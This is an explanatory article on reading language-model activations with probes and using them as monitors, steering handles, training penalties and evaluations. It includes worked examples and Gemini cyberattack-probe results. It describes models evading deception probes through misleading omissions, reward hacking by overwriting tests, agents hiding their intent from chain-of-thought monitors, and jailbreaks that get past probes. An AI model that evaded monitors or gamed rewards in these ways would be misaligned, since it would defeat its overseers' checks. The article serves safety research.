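# Using a model's internal representations as monitors, steering handles, training signals and standing evaluations

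## How internal states are read, and four uses of the reading

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers that users never see. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether some concept is present. They initially probed for grammatical properties such as parts of speech, and have more recently probed for deception, harmful requests, or doubt about a fact.

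A model's activations may contain information that its text does not. For example, a false sentence reads the same whether the model lacks the correct fact or encodes it and writes something else. Probes also add little computation because the monitored model produces the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of misuse detection at Google DeepMind. Checking every exchange with a second, equally capable language model could double the computation.

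Developers use the reading in four ways. They raise an alarm when the score is high, change the model's internal representations to alter its behaviour, reward or penalise the model for its score during training, and repeat the measurement on each new model to compare the results.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activation. The length of this list is fixed for a given model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives a length of 4,096 for Meta's Llama models.

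Each layer adds to the values in the list it receives. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the running total as a shared channel, the "residual stream", which the model's components read from and write to. At any layer, the activation equals the token's starting values plus everything the components have added so far. Some components carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers often read the activation at the last token of a prompt, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

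### Building a probe

Training a probe begins with labelled examples. For a deception probe, a team might take factual statements and pair each one with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to deceive, or it might collect plain true and false sentences. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes probes of both kinds. The choice matters because the labels determine what the probe can learn. True and false sentences teach it about truth, which differs from honesty because a person can sincerely say something false.

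The team then runs every example through the model and records the activation, h, at one layer, often near the middle. Where an example has many tokens, the team can read the last one or average over them. It fits a list of weights w, as long as the activation, and a single number b, so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The product w·h means: multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies.

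The usual fitting method is logistic regression. Each text has a label y, which is +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and the method minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score. This loss is close to zero when the score has the right sign and is large in magnitude, and it grows as the score moves the wrong way. The team can convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then chooses a threshold above which a text counts as deceptive.

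This fitting changes only w and b. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers and insisted that measuring must never influence the model.

An example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose three honest texts give the activations (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and three deceptive texts give (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2). Neither number separates the groups by itself, because both groups have a 2 in first place and a 1 and a 2 in second place, but a combination of the two numbers does. One way to find a combination by hand, without the computer that logistic regression would need, is to subtract the honest average, (1, 2), from the deceptive average, (3, 1), which gives w = (2, −1). Setting b = −2.5 gives the point halfway between the averages a score of zero. The honest texts then score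 −3.5, −2.5 and −1.5, and the deceptive ones 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A new text with activation (3, 2) scores 2×3 − 1×2 − 2.5 = 1.5, so with a threshold of zero the probe flags it.

The logistic function turns that 1.5 into 0.82. This can be read as an 82% chance of deception only if someone has checked that the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 82% of texts with such a reading are deceptive.

More elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, or give some tokens more weight than others. A flexible probe can score well by memorising its examples, which reveals little about the model. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control in which researchers shuffle the labels, refit the probe and subtract its accuracy on the shuffled task from its accuracy on the real one. Simple linear probes tend to do well by this standard. But the control was designed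 for properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, where a probe would have to detect deception.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the team tries its probe on nine new texts. Four are deceptive and score 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Five are honest and score 0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags three of the four deceptive texts (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five honest ones (a false positive rate of 20%). If the team lowers the threshold to −1, the probe flags all four deceptive texts but still flags the same honest one. If the team raises it to 1, the probe flags no honest texts but still misses one deceptive text.

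The true and false positive rates both depend on the threshold, so neither is very informative without the other. A common practice is to fix the false positive rate and measure the true positive rate. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) sets the threshold so that 5% of the good cases in a validation set would trigger the monitor.

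The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The nine texts form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The deceptive text scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance.

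A further measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, the two measures are tied together:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 comes from comparing two random scores, one bad and one good. Their difference averages d′ standard deviations, but its variance is the sum of two equal variances, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single score. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the example of d′ = 0.752, which yields an area of 0.702. The last two columns below follow from their equation for the whole curve.

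| d′ | AUROC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |

Even a probe with a high AUROC of 0.92 misses well over half of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 1%. When bad cases are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If one text in a thousand is deceptive, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag 900 deceptive texts and 49,950 honest ones in a million, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

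### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns a sensible rule. For a language model, the action is usually a whole reply to a prompt. A scoring system grades the replies, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce replies like those with high grades. The scoring system is often itself a trained model that makes errors, and a language model can earn reward by exploiting them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through a flaw in the task or its scoring without doing what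 the designers intended.

Developers therefore commonly subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities for the next token move away from the reference model's. A large β keeps the two close together, and a small β leaves more room to pursue reward. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it cannot tell a move towards better answers from an equally large move towards a scoring error.

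### What each use assumes

The newest of the four uses is to make a probe's score a reward or a penalty in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) compares this with monitoring and steering, the two established uses. It notes that monitoring has relied on correlation and steering on causal effect.

| Use | What developers do with the reading | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
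| Monitor | Flag a text whose score passes the threshold | The correlation between score and concept holds on the text the monitor will meet |
| Steering handle | Add, remove or replace part of the activation | The representation causes the behaviour |
| Training signal | Reward, penalise or select outputs by their score | The correlation survives optimisation |
| Standing evaluation | Repeat the measurement on successive models and compare | Scores stay comparable across models and independent of how developers made them |

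An imagined case shows how much these conditions differ. An insurance company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its engineers build a deception probe from statements paired with instructions to be honest or to mislead, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on new pairs of the same kind.

Real customers do not instruct the assistant to mislead them. If the probe has learned to detect traces of that instruction, it may miss misleading answers that the assistant gives unprompted, and it may flag the answer when a customer asks for a bedtime story about a liar. So the engineers check a large sample of real answers against the policy documents and find that the probe flags 90% of the misleading answers and 1% of the sound ones. The probe works as a monitor for this traffic, whether or not the model itself uses what the probe detects. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025),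 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the wider field, also accept that correlation alone can be enough, provided it carries over to new data.

Next the engineers try to stop the deception by subtracting w from the activation. In the two-number example, this moves a typical deceptive text from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the honest average, and the score drops from 2.5 to −2.5. The arithmetic guarantees this drop, but the answer may not change. The later layers may depend on a third number, which the probe gives no weight and which has so far risen and fallen with the other two. In that case, the monitor worked because all three numbers moved together, but the edit changes only two of them. The assistant still writes the misleading answer, and a monitor that reads the edited activation no longer flags it. The engineers can find out whether the edit stops the deception only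 through a steering experiment, in which they change the representation and then check the behaviour.

Suppose the edit does reduce deception. They then add the probe's score to training as a penalty, alongside a reward for satisfied customers. Before training, 100 answers in every 10,000 mislead, and the probe flags 90 of them. The 10 it misses are literally true but omit an exclusion in the policy. These answers please customers and incur little penalty, so training makes them more common. Afterwards, 50 answers in 10,000 mislead, and the probe flags 10 of them. Deception has halved, but flagged answers have fallen by almost nine tenths, and undetected misleading answers have quadrupled from 10 to 40. The probe's true positive rate has dropped from 90% to 20%, although w and b are unchanged.

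This is semantic evasion, in which the model shifts to text that the probe already scored inaccurately. Training might also produce representation drift, in which the same text scores differently on the trained model's activations than on the original's. The engineers can keep drift out of the reward by taking activations from a frozen copy of the model, which training does not update, but the misleading omissions would score just as low there. The successful steering experiment doesn't help either, because a direction can cause some deception while other deception does not depend on it.

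A year later the company has a new model and wants to know whether it deceives less. Reusing the old w and b may give misleading scores because, as Alain and Bengio note, neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of the same network. If the new model represents everything as before but at half the size, the typical deceptive text moves from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) and its score falls from 2.5 to zero, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Dividing each activation by the typical size for its model, a step that *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes in its probe formula, would correct this. It would not help if the two numbers had swapped places, because the same text would then be at (1, 3) and score −3.5, as low as the lowest honest text in the original set.

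Fitting a fresh probe to the new model avoids both problems but creates another. According to Belinkov, a probe's measured performance depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model and the data that trained it, so a difference between two fresh probes' results may not reflect a difference in deception. The company's case is worse still if its engineers used the old probe to penalise the new model in training or to choose among candidate versions. A low score would then be partly a result of optimising for it, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses value once it becomes a target. A held-out monitor, used in neither training nor selection, would avoid that problem, but it would still have to measure two models with differently arranged internal representations on the same scale.

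## Why a signal can weaken once decisions depend on it

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them "for control purposes". The name now covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, someone wants a goal G but can act only on a proxy M. If a developer wants an honest model, G might be honesty and M a probe's honesty score, which is the deception score with its sign reversed.

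In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) see value in training on a probe's score despite Goodhart's law, because this training can reward good internal processes as well as good outputs.

### Choosing the best of ten

Regressional failure can occur without any training. The proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so picking the highest M tends to pick high noise as well as high G. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four failures because it affects every inexact measure.

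Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and releases the one with the best honesty score. Across checkpoints, the score has a correlation of 0.7 with actual honesty. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in actual honesty is 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations.

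A correlation of 0.7 means that honesty accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the score, and noise for the other 51%. On average, noise also accounts for 51% of the winner's lead.

Choosing from more checkpoints widens the gap between the gain in score and the gain in honesty. With 1,000 checkpoints, the expected gain is 3.24 standard deviations in score and 2.27 in honesty, but the honesty gain is still larger than it was with ten. If score and honesty follow a joint normal distribution, and the checkpoints are independent and have not adapted to the probe, then choosing from more of them never lowers expected honesty, although it raises honesty less than the score.

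The developer could score the winner again on new prompts before publishing a figure. This corrects the overstatement if the noise came from the choice of prompts, but the second score will also be inflated if the noise came from something the probe fails to detect.

### When selection or intervention changes the relationship

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A linear probe fitted to ordinary full-sentence answers could fail in a similar way. Searching over more answers can then make the chosen one worse, because the best-scoring of a million might be an empty refusal or a string of citations, a kind of text nobody tested the probe on.

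Causal failure comes from intervening on the system. In the simplest case, someone sets the score directly, as the insurance engineers did when they subtracted the probe's direction from the activation. The assistant could still mislead customers afterward. A less obvious case is intervening on a cause that the score and the behavior share. In the engineers' original data, an instruction to mislead caused the deceptive statement and perhaps also the high score. If the company filters such instructions out of its traffic, scores will fall, but the assistant may still mislead customers without being told to.

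In the adversarial variant, a second party has a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In their model of such cases, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A developer who trains a model on customer satisfaction plus a probe's honesty score uses an objective of the same form. If some misleading replies please customers and also score well, training can favor them even if the model doesn't know about the probe or intend to deceive anyone.

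### Direct and indirect pressure

The effect of training with a probe's score depends on where developers add the score. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Wong et al. paper, distinguishes two options in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers can add the score to the loss, which training minimises, and differentiate through the probe, or they can add it to the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model receives no gradient through the probe.

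A gradient gives, for every weight in the model, how much some quantity would change if that weight changed slightly. Let θ stand for the weights, y for a reply, h_θ(y) for the activation that the model computes on it, and s for the probe's deception score. With the score in the loss, the gradient includes

∇s(h_θ(y)) = w·∇h_θ(y)

which measures how each weight moves the activation along the probe's direction w. Training can therefore lower a reply's score by moving its activation, without changing a word of the reply. This is direct pressure on the representation.

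Reinforcement learning instead changes the probabilities of replies. If the model gives reply y with probability π_θ(y) and the reply earns R(y), the average reward is the sum of π_θ(y)R(y) over all replies. The gradient of π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) times the gradient of its logarithm, so for a fixed reward function the gradient of the average reward is

average over sampled replies of R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

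This is the policy gradient. The probe's score is part of R(y), which enters only as a number that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage the reply. The algorithm differentiates the probability of the text but not the probe, so the pressure on the representation is indirect.

If the probe reads the model being trained, the reward R also depends on θ. Suppose the reward is T(y) − λs(h_θ(y)), where T is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The exact gradient then has an extra term, −λ times the average of ∇s(h_θ(y)). The policy gradient omits this term, but it would be included if the score were part of the loss.

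In the two-number example, suppose the weights change gradually so that every activation rotates by 90 degrees, while the later layers compensate. A typical deceptive text moves from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and its score drops from 2.5 to −7.5, yet the model writes the same replies with the same probabilities throughout. Direct pressure can favour this change, but the policy gradient does not push the weights towards it, because log π_θ(y) stays constant. A comment on the LessWrong essay *No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes the general argument that multiplying every matrix that reads from the residual stream by A, and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse of A, rotates the representation without changing the policy.

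Taking the activations from a frozen copy of the model removes the reward's dependence on θ. The reward becomes T(y) − λs(h₀(y)), where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation. A given reply then gets the same score throughout training, so the model can improve its score only by writing something else. However, the developer has to run a second model over every reply, which loses some of the computational efficiency that makes probes attractive.

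### Changes in text and changes in representation

A reply's score on the trained model splits into two parts:

s(h_θ(y)) = s(h₀(y)) + [s(h_θ(y)) − s(h₀(y))]

The first part is the score on the original model, which depends only on the text. The part in brackets is the representation drift. Suppose the probe's scores for misleading replies averaged 2.5 before training, and that after training the model's misleading replies average −0.5 on its own activations and 0.5 on the original model's. The new wording lowered the average by 2 and drift lowered it by 1. The drop due to wording is semantic evasion if the probe already misjudged such text before training.

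Any training that changes the weights can move activations as a side effect, so drift alone does not show that the penalty caused it. But a penalty may encourage drift even without a gradient through the probe. When the probe reads live activations, training reinforces replies that happen to get low probe scores under the current weights, along with whatever computation made those replies likely. Wong and colleagues measured drift in runs that used an ordinary reward penalty.

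A frozen copy does not prevent semantic evasion, and how much occurs depends partly on the KL penalty. Suppose the insurance assistant has three possible replies: an honest one, a misleading one that the probe flags, and a misleading one that it does not flag. The honest reply earns 1 point for customer satisfaction and each misleading reply earns 2, but the flagged reply loses 3. At the known optimum for training with a KL penalty of size β, each reply's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β), where R is the reply's total reward.

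| Reply | Reward | Before training | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 90% | 95.8% | 37.7% |
| Misleading, flagged | −1 | 9% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| Misleading, missed | 2 | 1% | 2.9% | 62.2% |

At β = 1, training cuts misleading replies from 10% to 4.2%, but the probe detects fewer than a third of those that remain. At β = 0.2, most replies are misleading and the probe detects almost none of them. Both cases use the same probe, with the same data and frozen activations.

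*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that reinforcement learning will find lies that the probe misses, even when they are very rare. It gives the example of a probe so good that only one reply in 10,000 is an undetected lie, and suggests that even this may not be rare enough. The formula supports this. If the undetected lie starts out 10,000 times less likely than the honest reply and earns one point more, it becomes more likely than the honest reply at the optimum once β falls below about 0.11. A real training run may stop long before the optimum, and it cannot reinforce a reply that the model never produces. The essay is compatible with the rotation argument, because the policy gradient pushes towards texts that the probe misses without pushing towards hiding a fixed text from the probe.

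This effect depends on misleading replies earning more than honest ones. If honest replies also earned 2 points, missed lies would make up only about 1% of replies at β = 0.2, much the same as before training.

### Errors that training can exploit

A monitor's average accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how such training will go, because it doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested this in a coding environment where a model could cheat by overwriting the tests meant to check its program. They built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

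Their figures for a monitor with 90% accuracy show why it works. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, so a successful cheat earns 3.5. A 3-point penalty in 90% of cases lowers the average to 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt passes about 35% of the time and is wrongly penalized 10% of the time, so it averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average, regardless of wording.

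Suppose another monitor also catches 90% of cheats, but every cheat it misses has a paragraph of explanation after the code. A model that learns to add such a paragraph keeps the full 3.5 points every time it cheats. The second monitor offers no protection after training, even though it was as accurate as the first beforehand.

In the experiments, monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe and a real judge of equal or higher accuracy (the judge is a second language model that grades the replies). They also left the model at least as good at the coding task. This is fairly direct evidence that the pattern of errors matters, though it comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

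Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised a similar concern about human graders in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that people who rate a model's answers make predictable errors, so a system that predicts their ratings well will also predict which of their errors lead to higher ratings.

### The dispute over training on internals

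The same list contains a much-quoted objection to using interpretability in training. Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not say how large each effect would be. In the table above, better thoughts are the dominant effect at β = 1, and bad thoughts that are harder to detect are the dominant effect at β = 0.2.

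Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also reported, in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), that the outcome depended on how much optimisation pressure was applied. Their monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Adding the monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents under light optimisation. Under heavy optimisation, the agents still hacked their rewards at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intent in the chain of thought.

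Nanda responds to the general objection by arguing that all alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Researchers routinely accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. He thinks that whether to train on internals depends on empirical facts that nobody yet knows. Internals might also let developers specify things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda expects gradient descent to follow the easiest path, so a probe used in training may only need to be harder to evade than good behaviour is to learn. In the example of the imagined assistant, this condition held when honest replies were rewarded as much as misleading ones.

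One can accept Nanda's premise and reach the opposite conclusion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes the position of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects even to training on judgements of outputs. He argues that such training fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the remaining problems are harder to notice. The essay disagrees, pointing out that the leading alignment methods already train on proxies. It considers current models fairly well aligned as a result, but concedes that such training also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour.

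Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends a form of training on internals modelled on the human brain. Byrnes agrees that training language models on their internals in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that some innate reward responds to activity inside the person's model of the world. This reward changes what the person wants, but a separate process updates the beliefs that triggered it, so the reward doesn't directly train those beliefs to escape notice.

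Byrnes notes that language models lack this separation between beliefs and desires. A frozen copy reproduces part of it, because the reward cannot alter the activations that the probe reads, but training still changes every part of the model that people will use. A few days after publishing, Byrnes pointed out a weakness in his own design. If a system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that does not, reward will strengthen the second whenever it occurs. This is the same indirect pressure as in the table. He still considers his design less obviously doomed, since the reward cannot directly create the second plan.

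The phrase "most forbidden technique" comes from a different objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on a technique for analysing that method. Developers need the technique to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Even if training on a probe improved behaviour, developers could lose their means of checking the improvement.

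Developers could respond by training on some monitors and reserving others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends deciding which proxies to use for training and which for evaluation, because a proxy is much more useful for evaluation if training has not used it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also sees no strong principle that permits training on behaviour but forbids training on reasoning. But he insists that developers keep some test out of training and train on nothing remotely similar to it. Unlike Mowshowitz's rule, his would allow a probe in the reward, but merely setting aside a second probe would not satisfy it.

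The similarity condition is hard to verify. Two probes fitted to the same examples may miss the same lies, and even separately developed monitors can share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found that text optimized to get past one judge also got past three others not used in training. One advantage of probes over monitors that read the chain of thought is that a team can fit new probes after training, on other data and at other layers. But the new probes may also miss the misleading replies if those replies now contain something that none of the labelled examples contain.

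A stable score on a reserved test may not prove that a signal is undamaged either. OpenAI accidentally let graders see several models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, then found that its measure of how well monitors could use that reasoning had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this moderately strong evidence against important damage, because it rules out a huge and easily measured effect. The review adds that the result also fits some plausible accounts in which the training seriously damaged monitorability.

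## Accuracy studies: probes as monitors

How much accuracy a probe can lose through training depends on how accurate it was beforehand. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report some of the most detailed figures, for probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

### Screening prompts for cyberattacks

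The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt, and they classify the prompt rather than the reply. Harmful prompts are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may be studying security. The team therefore tested the probes on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks, as well as on ordinary coding requests.

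The training set contained 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and the test prompts deliberately differed from them. Some embedded the request in whole code repositories, with prompts running up to about a million tokens. Others built up to an attack over several conversation turns, used known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), or retold the attack as a story.

The team set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same requests. The team chose the "selected" probe for its further experiments.

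| Error on test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
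| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks retold as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

### Pooling over a million tokens

The linear probe misses 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones because of how it combines tokens. It gives every token a score and takes the average,

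s = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

where x_j is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the ten tokens of an attack score +5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is +2, and a threshold of zero catches the attack. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.94, and the attack gets through.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It passes each activation through a small neural network to get y_j, then averages the values v·y_j, weighting each token in proportion to exp(q·y_j), where the vectors q and v are learned. If attack tokens get 100 times the weight of other tokens, the average in the 1,000-token prompt rises to about +2. In a million-token prompt, it falls back to −0.99 because the harmless tokens' combined weight is much larger than the attack's.

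Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. One of the team's maximum-based probes caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

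The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages within sliding ten-token windows and takes the highest, so a request stands out from a long prompt but a single odd token has less influence. An ordinary attention probe did about as well, with a weighted error of 2.38%, once the team trained it on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The activations therefore already contained the necessary information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

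Better pooling helped less with the other shifts. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, where the malicious purpose may be spread over messages that look harmless individually, so that no ten-token window contains it. It also missed 42% of the attacks retold as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

Whether the probes match the language models overall depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. With the weights above, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than any of the probes. In an earlier version of the analysis, a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe had a lower weighted error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). At that setting the probe missed 39% of multi-turn attacks, and the team raised the weight because misses had become so common. The probes are clearly cheaper,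 costing less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks, and a monitor detects 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless prompt in 10,500, for half the alarms to be correct. The selected Gemini probe flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which would give about 7,000 false alarms per million requests.

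Even measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n. Google DeepMind's test set had 33,132 ordinary short prompts, so no false alarms on those would have put the limit at 0.009%, which is just low enough. It had only 812 ordinary long prompts, so although the attention probe flagged none of them, the upper limit on its true rate is still 0.37%.

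A developer who blocks every flagged prompt would therefore mostly be blocking harmless users. If the developer instead sends flagged prompts to a second monitor that uses more compute, that monitor has to check only 10,094 of the million prompts. If it confirms 80% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, 76 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts remain, so 43% of the final alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If the same suspicious words trigger false alarms in both monitors, and the second confirms 30% of the first's false alarms, about 3,000 harmless prompts remain and only 2.5% of the final alarms are correct.

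### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a language model. Their system accepts prompts the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower test error than either part alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

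The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the team drew its cost curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to overstate how well the best one performs.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. It also found that adding a language model to a probe improved results even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different errors. The combinations often matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but they did not beat the best language model, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt.

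Their system sends the language model the cases with probe scores closest to the median and averages the two monitors' scores. This works on their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, a conversation with the median score would be plainly harmless, so the rule would send the language model the wrong cases.

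### Probes of adjustable depth

A probe can also serve as its own second stage. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply the numbers in the activation together. Suppose activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) come from harmful prompts, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from harmless ones. No weighted sum separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.

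An activation with 4,096 numbers would need almost 17 million weights for its pairwise products alone. To avoid this, the method builds the term of degree k from a limited number of directions u_r:

Σ λ_r (z·u_r)^k

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, and λ_r is the weight given to direction r. The product in the example needs only two directions, because z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)². With the 64 directions used in the experiments, the second-degree term needs about 262,000 weights.

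Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the probe still works if the calculation stops early. After each degree, the probe classifies the prompt if the logistic function of the running score is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it computes the next term. This often performed about as well as computing all five degrees on every prompt, while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

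The full fifth-degree probe was only slightly better than a linear one. Across four models, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher out of 100. The experiments used WildGuardMix, a public collection with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. The shift from held-back training data to the test set lowered scores for every kind of probe by 9 to 14 points, far more than the extra terms added.

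### High-stakes conversations and deception

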